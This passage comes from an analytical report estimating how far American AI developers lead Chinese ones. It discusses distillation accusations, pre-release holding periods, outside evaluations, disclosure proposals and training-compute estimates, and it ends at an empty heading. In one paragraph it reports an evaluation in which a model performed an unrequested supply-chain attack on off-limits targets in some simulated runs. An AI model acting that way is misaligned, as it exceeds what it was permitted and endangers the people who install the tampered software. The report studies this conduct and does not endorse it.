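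The ministry is right that distillation is common. As Sokhansanj notes, Elon Musk testified in court that AI companies generally distil one another's models, and that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's. Some American followers may therefore depend on American leaders too, so comparing two closed American labs doesn't necessarily mean comparing independent developers.

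The detailed evidence comes from the accusers' own records, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument because it supports limits on chip exports to China and says that Chinese progress, which others cite as proof that the limits fail, depends significantly on copied capabilities. But OpenAI and Google report similar activity, and CNAS also cites Chinese sources. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Some leading Chinese developers very likely train on the outputs of American models, but it is much less certain how much later they would have reached the same level without them.

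### How many months does it save?

None of the accusations gives a figure in months. The September advisory claims that distillation lets Chinese models "continually close the technology gap" without high research costs, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But lower costs don't necessarily help a developer finish sooner, because it can spend the savings on other projects. According to Asia Times, the April memo conceded that models distilled this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

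The 16 million exchanges contain enough data to matter, at least for some labs. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that they contain 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the data used in one stage of DeepSeek-R1's post-training, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 billion tokens, and says that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude", though a third would be only 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek had just 150,000 of the exchanges. If these were of average length, they contain between 1.4 and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than the 6.4 billion used in that stage of R1's training.

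This strengthens Sokhansanj's objection that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude and yet makes some of China's strongest models. If the volume of distillation largely determined capability, MiniMax should be well ahead of DeepSeek. But Anthropic's count covers only the exchanges it detected on Claude, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into its own model, others can distil from that one. DeepSeek could then benefit from Claude without querying it much.

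DeepSeek used the outputs of its open model R1 to train smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a technique called distillation. From the results, Epoch AI infers that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The size of the smaller model mattered a lot on harder problems. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, the 32-billion-parameter model 72.6% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 28.9%. On MATH, even the smallest model scored 83.9%, against R1's 97.3%. A single benchmark could therefore greatly overstate the effect of distillation.

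For a broader range of skills, Epoch AI uses Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as its example. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so the sixfold reduction in tokens is an upper limit on what distillation contributed. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Labs still have to do a lot of reinforcement learning themselves, and distilled models may do better on familiar benchmarks than in general use.

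Converting a saving in compute into months requires knowing how fast the follower's effective compute grows, counting both chips and better methods:

months saved = 12 × ln(saving factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

A threefold reduction in the compute needed saves the follower about nine and a half months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, but less than six months if it grows tenfold. These growth rates are illustrative. The formula assumes that compute limits the follower, so a lab short of good data or experienced researchers could save much less time.

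Moonshot has been accused of copying Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Because of the US suspension, Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when K3 came out. That is enough time for some post-training but very little for a large pre-training run, which took about 55 days for DeepSeek-V3. If Moonshot did copy Fable, the copying probably helped in the final stage of training, when K3 was already well advanced. Older Claude models had been available for longer and could have contributed more.

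Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the base models nor the data, and that such runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models do better on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or that they worked hardest on the skills that sell. CNAS thinks distillation must be worthwhile because competitive firms invest so much in it. It is fair to infer from this that the firms find distillation valuable, but they would make the same investment to save money as to save time.

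### Withholding when substitutes are available

Commey's paper on withholding analyzes the two-route problem using probabilities. The lab can restrict a model, publish its weights with or without safeguards, or give selected defenders a head start. If the lab restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. Each group has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, independent of the other's success, and a substitute is either good enough or useless.

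Under these assumptions, restriction favors adversaries in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. In Commey's baseline, adversaries take 1.05 years on average and defenders take 1.43. After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing its weights therefore increases defenders' expected benefit at that date more than adversaries'. Publication may still be the worse policy, because casual attackers, who would rarely find a substitute themselves, gain almost the full benefit of a release, and nobody can recall published weights.

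If an adversary already has a substitute, restricting the model doesn't weaken that adversary and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey finds restriction justified in that case only if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting damage to outweigh what everyone else loses. Similarly, the lower rows of the table above show that the leader gains no further lead by waiting once the follower has reached the level.

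The paper's "restriction" is broader than a holding period because it includes selling access to a hosted model while keeping the weights private. Adversaries can distil a hosted model, so distillation contributes to the rate at which they find substitutes. They can't do this during a true holding period, so the rate should jump when the leader opens access. Commey, however, keeps the rate constant and assumes that the actors don't learn from one another's success.

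The inputs are also illustrative. At the baseline rate, an adversary has a 27% chance of finding a substitute within four months, but this is not an estimate of the chance that a Chinese lab catches up during a four-month hold. Commey stresses that the lag between release dates is different from the time an actor needs to get a substitute, and that this time is still unmeasured. The paper therefore supports the reasoning about two routes but gives no value for *d* or for the time the follower would need working alone.

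### Have followers slowed down?

If followers depend on American releases, longer holds should slow them down. The measured lead is a poor test of this, because a longer hold doesn't change it if the follower is fully dependent. In that case, Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models would be the same whether longer American holds had slowed the followers or the holds had not changed.

A follower's own rate of progress is more useful. If the leader starts holding models three months longer before release, a follower that learns from those models should fall about three months behind its previous trend. Kimi K3 was on trend on the ECI, but OpenAI had released a better model in March 2026, so a teacher at K3's level had been available for months. K3's result therefore can't show what happens when American labs don't release models at a given level.

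Hiding a model's reasoning has had no clear effect either. CNAS reports that many American developers hide their models' step-by-step reasoning so that rivals can't train on it. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, yet DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after o1-preview. R1 might have come even sooner if OpenAI had shown the full reasoning. After January 2025 other developers could get reasoning data from R1, so American secrecy mattered less.

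The timing of the alleged distillation does little to show whether it helped Chinese labs catch up. The longest Chinese lag in Epoch AI's data, the one behind GPT-4, ended before the "late 2024" start date in the US advisory. Chinese labs got closer afterwards, but reasoning models arrived in the same period and gave every lab a new way to improve.

The only reports of a slowdown come from Reuters' unnamed sources, who partly blamed American safeguards against distillation for delays at Moonshot and Z.ai. If they are right, access to American models affects when these companies finish their own. But both companies also face chip shortages. Moonshot reportedly turned to other American models, so losing access to one may delay a follower less than losing access to all of them.

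Hacking could provide a better test because the strongest American hacking abilities have stayed restricted for longer than other abilities. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview at hacking before any developer offers that ability to the general public, its developer can't have needed to learn from a public model at that level. If Chinese models keep to their usual pace on general tests but stall in hacking until a public release, that would be good evidence that they depend on released models, provided their developers were trying equally hard at both.

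## Tests of unreleased models and accounts from insiders

METR's early access to GPT-5 showed that OpenAI had the model at least four weeks before releasing it. Any dated test before launch gives similar evidence, because it shows that the developer had reached the measured score by the test date at the latest.

Using the test date for the leader gives a minimum for the true lead:

true lead ≥ measured lead + time from the leader's test to its release − follower's holding period

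Suppose the measured lead is seven months, an outsider tested the leader's model two months before release, and the follower held its own model for one month before releasing it. The true lead is then at least 7 + 2 − 1 = 8 months.

### Models that outsiders tested early

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can handle. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, and The Decoder reported a horizon of at least 16 hours.

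METR added its Mythos Preview result to its public chart on 8 May, 31 days after the restricted preview began. Such a delay is normal. A test usually takes at least one to two weeks because METR has to set up access, run about a thousand attempts and have people check suspicious successes for cheating. METR also doesn't publish results until a model is public. An analyst who dated Mythos Preview by when it appeared on the chart would place it later than its release.

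The gain also depends on the day in March when METR tested Mythos Preview. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models from 16 February to 16 March. If METR tested Mythos Preview during that exercise and finished by its last day, the test came at least 22 days before the preview. If METR tested it on 31 March, the gain is only seven days.

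The full hold before the preview is known to be 42 days, so this case also lets us check the method. The outside test would have revealed about half of the hold using the earlier date and a sixth using the later one. One case is weak evidence for a general rule, but if tests usually reveal half of the hold, OpenAI had GPT-5 for about eight weeks before release, twice as long as METR did.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are independent evidence of how capable the model was, but they can't establish an earlier capability date than Anthropic's own.

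AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September, after the model's release, according to The Next Web. In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others install) in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the result reflects abilities that most customers never had access to. It also partly measures conduct, since a model could be capable of the attack but not attempt it.

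| Test | Date of test | Result | Release | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5 | Access from 10 July 2025 | Horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | 7 August 2025 | 28, if the first version was as good |
| METR, early Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Horizon of at least 16 hours | 7 April 2026 (restricted preview) | At least 7, or at least 22 if METR finished by 16 March |
| AISI, Mythos Preview | Not established | One of its largest jumps in cyber skill | 7 April 2026 (restricted preview) | Not established |
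| AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Before release, day not established | Unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs | September 2026 | Not established |

OpenAI's own tests in early August are more useful for dating Astra, because they already imply a hold of at least 25 days.

METR's result for Mythos Preview has another weakness. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound. If a Chinese model also scored at least 16 hours a year later, the two models could be equally capable or far apart, so the year between the tests wouldn't measure the lead.

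### The models Anthropic kept

The most detailed outside look at unreleased models, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and draws on internal data that included scores for models nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones. Anthropic completed the training runs for Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice of holding models back is at least that old.

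Anthropic's August risk report includes Model 2, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats the models in that report as the ones Anthropic had on 15 July. Model 2 was still unreleased when METR published its review on 5 November, so Anthropic had held it back for at least 113 days. But if Fable 5.1, which came out in early September, was as good as Model 2, the public got that level of capability after about seven weeks.

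On an internal test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview beats Mythos 5 on this test but scores slightly lower on Anthropic's version of the ECI. An analyst could therefore date "Mythos level" capability differently depending on which of Anthropic's own measures they used.

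Including unreleased models also changes the estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving. Using Anthropic's version of the ECI, METR finds that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Haiku 5.5, a small released model, had given a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

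After a year, a trend line rising at 1.9 times the old rate is ahead of one rising at 1.7 times by 0.2 years of progress at the old rate. At the faster rate, that much progress takes 12 × 0.2 ÷ 1.9, or about 1.3 months. This is a rough guess at how much progress the public models miss, and it could easily be wrong, because the confidence interval includes 1.7 and a few extra points at the end of a series can tilt a trend line a lot. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement.

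Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that full disclosure "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." If he is right, publishing the evidence would shorten the lead that analysts want to measure.

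### Results without a comparable score

Developers sometimes publish an unreleased model's work without giving its scores on any common test. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. According to The Next Web, the manuscripts include a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one special class of objects, and OpenAI warns that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

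The checked proofs are strong evidence that OpenAI had a model capable of that mathematics by 6 October. They don't measure its lead over Chinese developers, and waiting for a Chinese model to prove the same theorems wouldn't either. A later model may have trained on the published proofs, and developers have little reason to spend computing power on solved problems. New problems of similar difficulty would give a better estimate, but only if OpenAI also ran the October version of its model on them.

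Mythos Preview is the better precedent because Anthropic published its scores on many standard tests while only selected partners could use it. Analysts such as scaling01 could therefore compare it with Chinese models on the same scale.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of the 20 with a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal and four expected public release. The other six gave more complicated answers, for instance that it would depend on government intervention.

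The arguments for keeping models internal were mostly commercial. In 12 of the 25 interviews, researchers mentioned the advantage over competitors, and in ten they mentioned limited computing power. A chip that serves customers can't run experiments at the same time, and one participant suggested that $100,000 of computing could do research worth $1 million in salaries. On this view, a company keeps a model internal for as long as it is more valuable in the laboratory than on sale, possibly permanently. In ten interviews, participants mentioned the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models. A startup founder thought people overestimate how likely labs are to keep models secret, because labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year."

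The study's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for those who expected companies to *increasingly* reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. That is a weaker prediction, which someone who expects companies to differ could also make.

Neither figure is evidence of how long any developer actually held back a model. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview was usable. The team invited 182 researchers and 25 agreed, of whom only seven worked at a frontier company at the time. Claude sorted the transcripts into the categories that produced the 50% and 20% figures. Still, Anthropic later handled Model 2 the way the larger group had predicted, so their forecast deserves some credit.

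### "Four to six months ahead"

The claim that companies' internal models run four to six months ahead of their public ones is hard to trace to anyone with inside access. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says that companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones, but he doesn't say how many months ahead they are. Delaney and colleagues write that the most capable systems typically stay internal for "weeks or months" and that the exact length is often unknown. The four-to-six-month figure may come from the release delays of two well-known models, 117 days for o3 and six months or a little more for GPT-4.

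Those cases are old, and the delays with known dates from 2026 are mostly shorter. Anthropic took six weeks to offer Mythos Preview to partners and 15 weeks to sell a model of similar general ability. Model 2's delay had reached 16 weeks by early November. "Run ahead" also implies a constant gap. A company that finishes one model, holds it for four months and only then finishes the next is ahead of its own products during the hold but level with them on release day. To stay four months ahead, it would need a queue of finished models.

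Even a named insider's figure could be unreliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated that its latest model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimates that progress across the whole company has roughly doubled. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the company. A staff member's guess about how many months their company is ahead could be wrong in the same way, especially if they compare the best internal result they have seen with the average public one.

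Wildeford also thinks companies run their models with vastly more computing power than customers do (he says 10,000 times, which sounds like a figure of speech). More computing power at the time of use can make the same model better at hard tasks, so a company could have a lead over its customers that dates can't capture, even if it released the model on the day it first worked.

### Testers see mostly American models

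American developers have let outsiders test some of their unreleased models, but there is little sign that Chinese developers have done the same. All four companies in the February–March exercise were American. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. The 12 marked as partnerships all cover OpenAI or Anthropic models, and the three without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. METR's report on GPT-5 came out on launch day, whereas its reports on DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 came out 48 and 44 days after release. Early access usually comes through a partnership, but not every partnership includes it. For example, METR published on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet four months after its launch.

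An analyst who moves the American date back to a test and leaves the Chinese date at release will get the wrong lead, usually one that is too long:

error = follower's holding period − the part of the leader's hold that the test missed

Dating Mythos Preview by a test on 16 March leaves out the 20 days its American developer had already held it, from 24 February. The error in the estimated lead is the difference between those 20 days and the time a Chinese developer holds a model that reaches the same level. If the Chinese developer holds its model for 30 days, the estimate is ten days too long, and if it holds the model for 72 days, as DeepSeek may have done with V4, the estimate is 52 days too long. If it holds the model for only two days, the estimate is 18 days too short.

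Better information about the American side removes this accidental balance. If the analyst counts from 24 February itself, none of the American holding period is missed, and the lead is overestimated by the whole Chinese holding period. More access to American labs can therefore make a one-sided comparison less accurate, and American labs are where access is improving. The sensible response is to subtract a range of plausible holding periods for the follower, even when nobody has dated its model.

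Some outsiders see Chinese developers' models before release, such as the chipmakers that reportedly prepared for V4 and the beta testers of V4.1 Flash. But chipmakers have no reason to publish scores, and beta testers usually get access shortly before launch.

### Disclosures that would supply the dates

Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a new risk report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable model internally. If the model invalidates the old argument for safety, the company would have 14 days to report. Otherwise, it would report every three months. The evidence would include scores on hard benchmarks or on a combined index such as the ECI. Under this rule, a report on Mythos Preview would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before Anthropic announced the model, and readers could have used the report's date to estimate the start of internal use to within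 two weeks.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They favour RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Both would allow comparison with a follower's released models, though the best models may soon score too high for either test to separate them. Reporting every 90 days would be too coarse on its own, because an uncertainty of three months is as large as most of the distortions. Most of the precision would have to come from the reports triggered by updates, but a company can decide for itself which updates are major.

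Their example disclosures still leave out the date on which a model first worked, which a regulator could add in one line. Secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing dates than to disclosing most other details, because a date is still useful for estimating a developer's lead after the model is obsolete. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers tell auditors about a model's family first and the public a little later. Developers could also give dates and scores to auditors first, then publish them once a successor is on sale.

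METR wants to repeat its exercise at intervals that don't depend on model launches, which would show how capable the companies' best internal models were on known dates. The spring exercise was poorly suited to measuring leads because METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and any participant could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

All these plans would mainly produce dates from American developers. Delaney and colleagues wrote theirs for laws in California and New York and for the European code of practice, and METR depends on companies volunteering. But open-weight developers could easily provide the missing information. DeepSeek has already published the chip-hours for V3, and adding the date training ended would have revealed very little more.

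## Training-compute estimates as a check on release-based leads

Few developers publish chip-hours as DeepSeek did for V3, but outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. These estimates could help check a lead based on release dates, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips, and the buildings that house them are visible long before the model is released. They also give a reason to doubt that a follower has caught up when it seems to have done so with a tenth of the leader's compute.

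### How analysts estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts operations:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

When a model processes a token during training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the analyst counts only those. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10²⁴ that Epoch AI lists.

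The second method estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieves, typically 30–50%. Training OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of peak, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Developers of closed models often disclose too little for either method. Analysts can then estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by finding how much compute other models needed to score as well. These estimates can't be used to check a lead, because they are derived from the same scores that the analyst wants to check. Epoch AI advises leaving them out of any study of how compute relates to benchmarks.

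Even the better estimates are rough. Epoch AI labels each one Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning that it has 90% confidence that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively.

### What data centres reveal before a release

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to track a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building, with the capacity of about 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips, was running by June 2025, judging by its finished structure and signs of motion in the cooling fans. Two more buildings were running by August 2026, which brought the site's capacity to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

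Such dates limit how early a developer could have finished training a model there. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of its peak speed, the whole site would need about 90 days to perform that many. A run of that size starting on 18 August 2026, the date of the image showing the third building at work, would have finished in mid-November. The same run would have taken more than a year with the first building alone.

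Early tests by outsiders give a minimum holding period, and data centres can give a maximum:

holding period ≤ release date − (date the chips started work + shortest possible training time)

For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* dates the launch of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre to August 2024, and xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. If xAI trained Grok 3 entirely at Colossus 1 and the training took at least three months, xAI held the finished model for at most about three and a half months before announcing it.

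To use this limit, an analyst has to know which chips trained which model. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs behind released models. A new site could therefore run experiments for months before it starts a final training run.

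The length of the run is uncertain too. Epoch AI finds that training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. If a run takes anywhere from three to nine months, the date a site opened isn't enough to date a finished model to within a month or two.

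### A compute lag of 34 months

The compute lag is the time since the leader last trained a model with no more compute than the follower's model. It must count only the leader's flagship models, because leaders also train small ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, used an estimated 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Counting gpt-oss-120b would put Moonshot less than six months behind OpenAI in compute, although OpenAI's flagship models had long used much more.

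The figures below come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Label | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | No estimate | — | 147.3 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |

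K2.5 used less than a third of GPT-4's estimated compute, and later American flagships with compute estimates used more than GPT-4. The leader's last flagship with no more compute than K2.5 therefore came out before GPT-4, which puts K2.5 at least 34 months behind in compute. But K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, between models from the spring and summer of 2025, which puts it less than six months behind on that measure.

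The 34-month lag is uncertain. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one-in-four chance that K2.5 used more compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate, which would raise the chance to about three in ten. If K2.5 used five times the listed amount, which is within the estimate's margin of error, the last American flagship with a lower estimate would be Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and the lag would fall to 19 months.

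### Why K2.5 scores so much higher than GPT-4

Better algorithms explain much of the mismatch. Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. That compounds to a factor of 23 over the 34 months between the two releases, which would make K2.5's compute equivalent to about 6.5 times GPT-4's. The multiple would be only 2 at the low end of the range and 47 at the high end.

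Post-training has also become more productive. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Since late 2024, reasoning methods have let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though Epoch AI cautions that this estimate is based on limited data. Reasoning methods are an algorithmic advance, so one can't simply multiply this saving by the factor of 23.

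Followers may save more compute by distilling a leader's models or copying its methods. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times as much. A preview of o1 had come out only four months before R1. But some of DeepSeek's savings came from its own inventions, and nobody has separated those from the savings that came from what it learned from OpenAI.

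Moonshot's researchers had less compute than the leaders but most of the same methods, so a compute lag of 34 months doesn't mean that they were working with the knowledge of early 2023.

### Turning a compute gap into months

A better comparison measures both developers' compute on the same date and accounts for improvements in methods. The earlier formula for the months saved by distillation also converts a compute gap into months of lead if we replace the saving factor with the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's.

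Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model companies as having about a tenth of the compute of their frontier competitors. It also reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year. With threefold algorithmic progress a year as well, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage amounts to about ten months of growth.

Epoch AI's average American lead over China, measured by releases, is seven months. If distillation and imitation halve the follower's disadvantage, the formula also gives a lead of about seven months, without any hidden delay. If they cut it to a third, in line with Epoch AI's guess about distillation, the lead would be only about five months. The estimates therefore don't establish that the true lead is ten months, with three of them hidden because American developers hold models longer before release.

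The estimated lead also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Going by Epoch AI's estimates, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship models only tripled in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If algorithmic progress adds another factor of three each year, effective compute grows a little less than fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute disadvantage amounts to a lag of more than 17 months, or about nine if distillation cuts the disadvantage by a factor of three. A range of five to 17 months is too wide to show whether one developer held its models three months longer than the other before release.

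### The training dates are missing here too

Epoch AI lists compute alongside publication and release dates, but not the date training ended. Unequal release delays therefore distort the compute lag as they do the measured lead. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training in August 2022 would lengthen K2.5's compute lag from 34 months to 41 or 42, minus the time Moonshot held K2.5 before releasing it.

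An Epoch AI essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's technique for reasoning models within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, but cautions that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time earlier. Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic's actual lag behind OpenAI is therefore unknown.

Unequal release delays distort the lag in training compute proportionally less. Seven extra months would lengthen a 34-month lag by only a fifth, but would double Epoch AI's estimate of the average US lead over China. This does little to help correct the estimated lead in capability, because that correction requires the same missing dates.

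### When more compute produces a weaker model

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a little over five months earlier. OpenAI could improve a smaller model faster through post-training, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data or spare computing power to do the same with a model of GPT-4.5's size. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it was released in August 2025, so anyone judging capability by training compute would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had gone backwards. OpenAI's spending on research computing was still growing, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so only the final training run seems to have shrunk.

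A large unreleased model isn't necessarily a strong one. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Comparisons of training compute between companies can be even more misleading. In an earlier edition of the ECI, Epoch AI gave Grok 3 a score of 138.7 and DeepSeek-R1 a score of 139.3, although Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute. The version of Grok 3 tested had no separate reasoning setting, which probably explains part of the result. Still, the models came out within a month of each other, so general progress in algorithms can't explain the result.

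It also isn't always clear which compute to count. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the large model's compute. If a Chinese model was trained on Claude's output, this would add some of Anthropic's compute to the Chinese developer's total. Epoch AI's database records compute for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column, so the main figure may leave out some post-training.

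The newest closed models often have no training-compute estimate. Epoch AI lists none for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. It labels its estimate for GPT-5 "Speculative", so the true value could be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The bottom of that range is below the estimate for Kimi K2.5.

### Whose chips are they?

When figures for individual models are missing, analysts can compare the two countries' chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and Chinese companies just over 5%, a ratio of about 14 to one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production, and finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. By the same formula, assuming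 15-fold yearly growth, the difference between the two ratios corresponds to about three months of lead.

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Using the high estimate instead of the low one nearly doubles China's total, which changes the estimated lead by almost another three months.

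Rented chips are even harder to assign to a developer. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad, which neither the ownership count nor the smuggling estimate includes. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent almost all of theirs, so a list of chip owners can't be used to work out how much either company has. Together with xAI, they used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American total is therefore a poor measure of the leading developer's resources.

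Chinese data centres are also less well documented. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little. The Federal Reserve also leaves Chinese plans out of its chart of future expansion.

Figures for domestic chip production overstate the American advantage. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. But China's top developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, still relied mainly on Nvidia chips when Epoch AI examined the question, so Huawei's production understates the compute they can use for training.

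The two countries' largest sites are easier to compare. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, so on that trend Horinger is about as large as the record holder was 27 months earlier. That gap would seriously handicap a developer that wanted to train a very large model at one site, but developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

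### Testing a claim of parity

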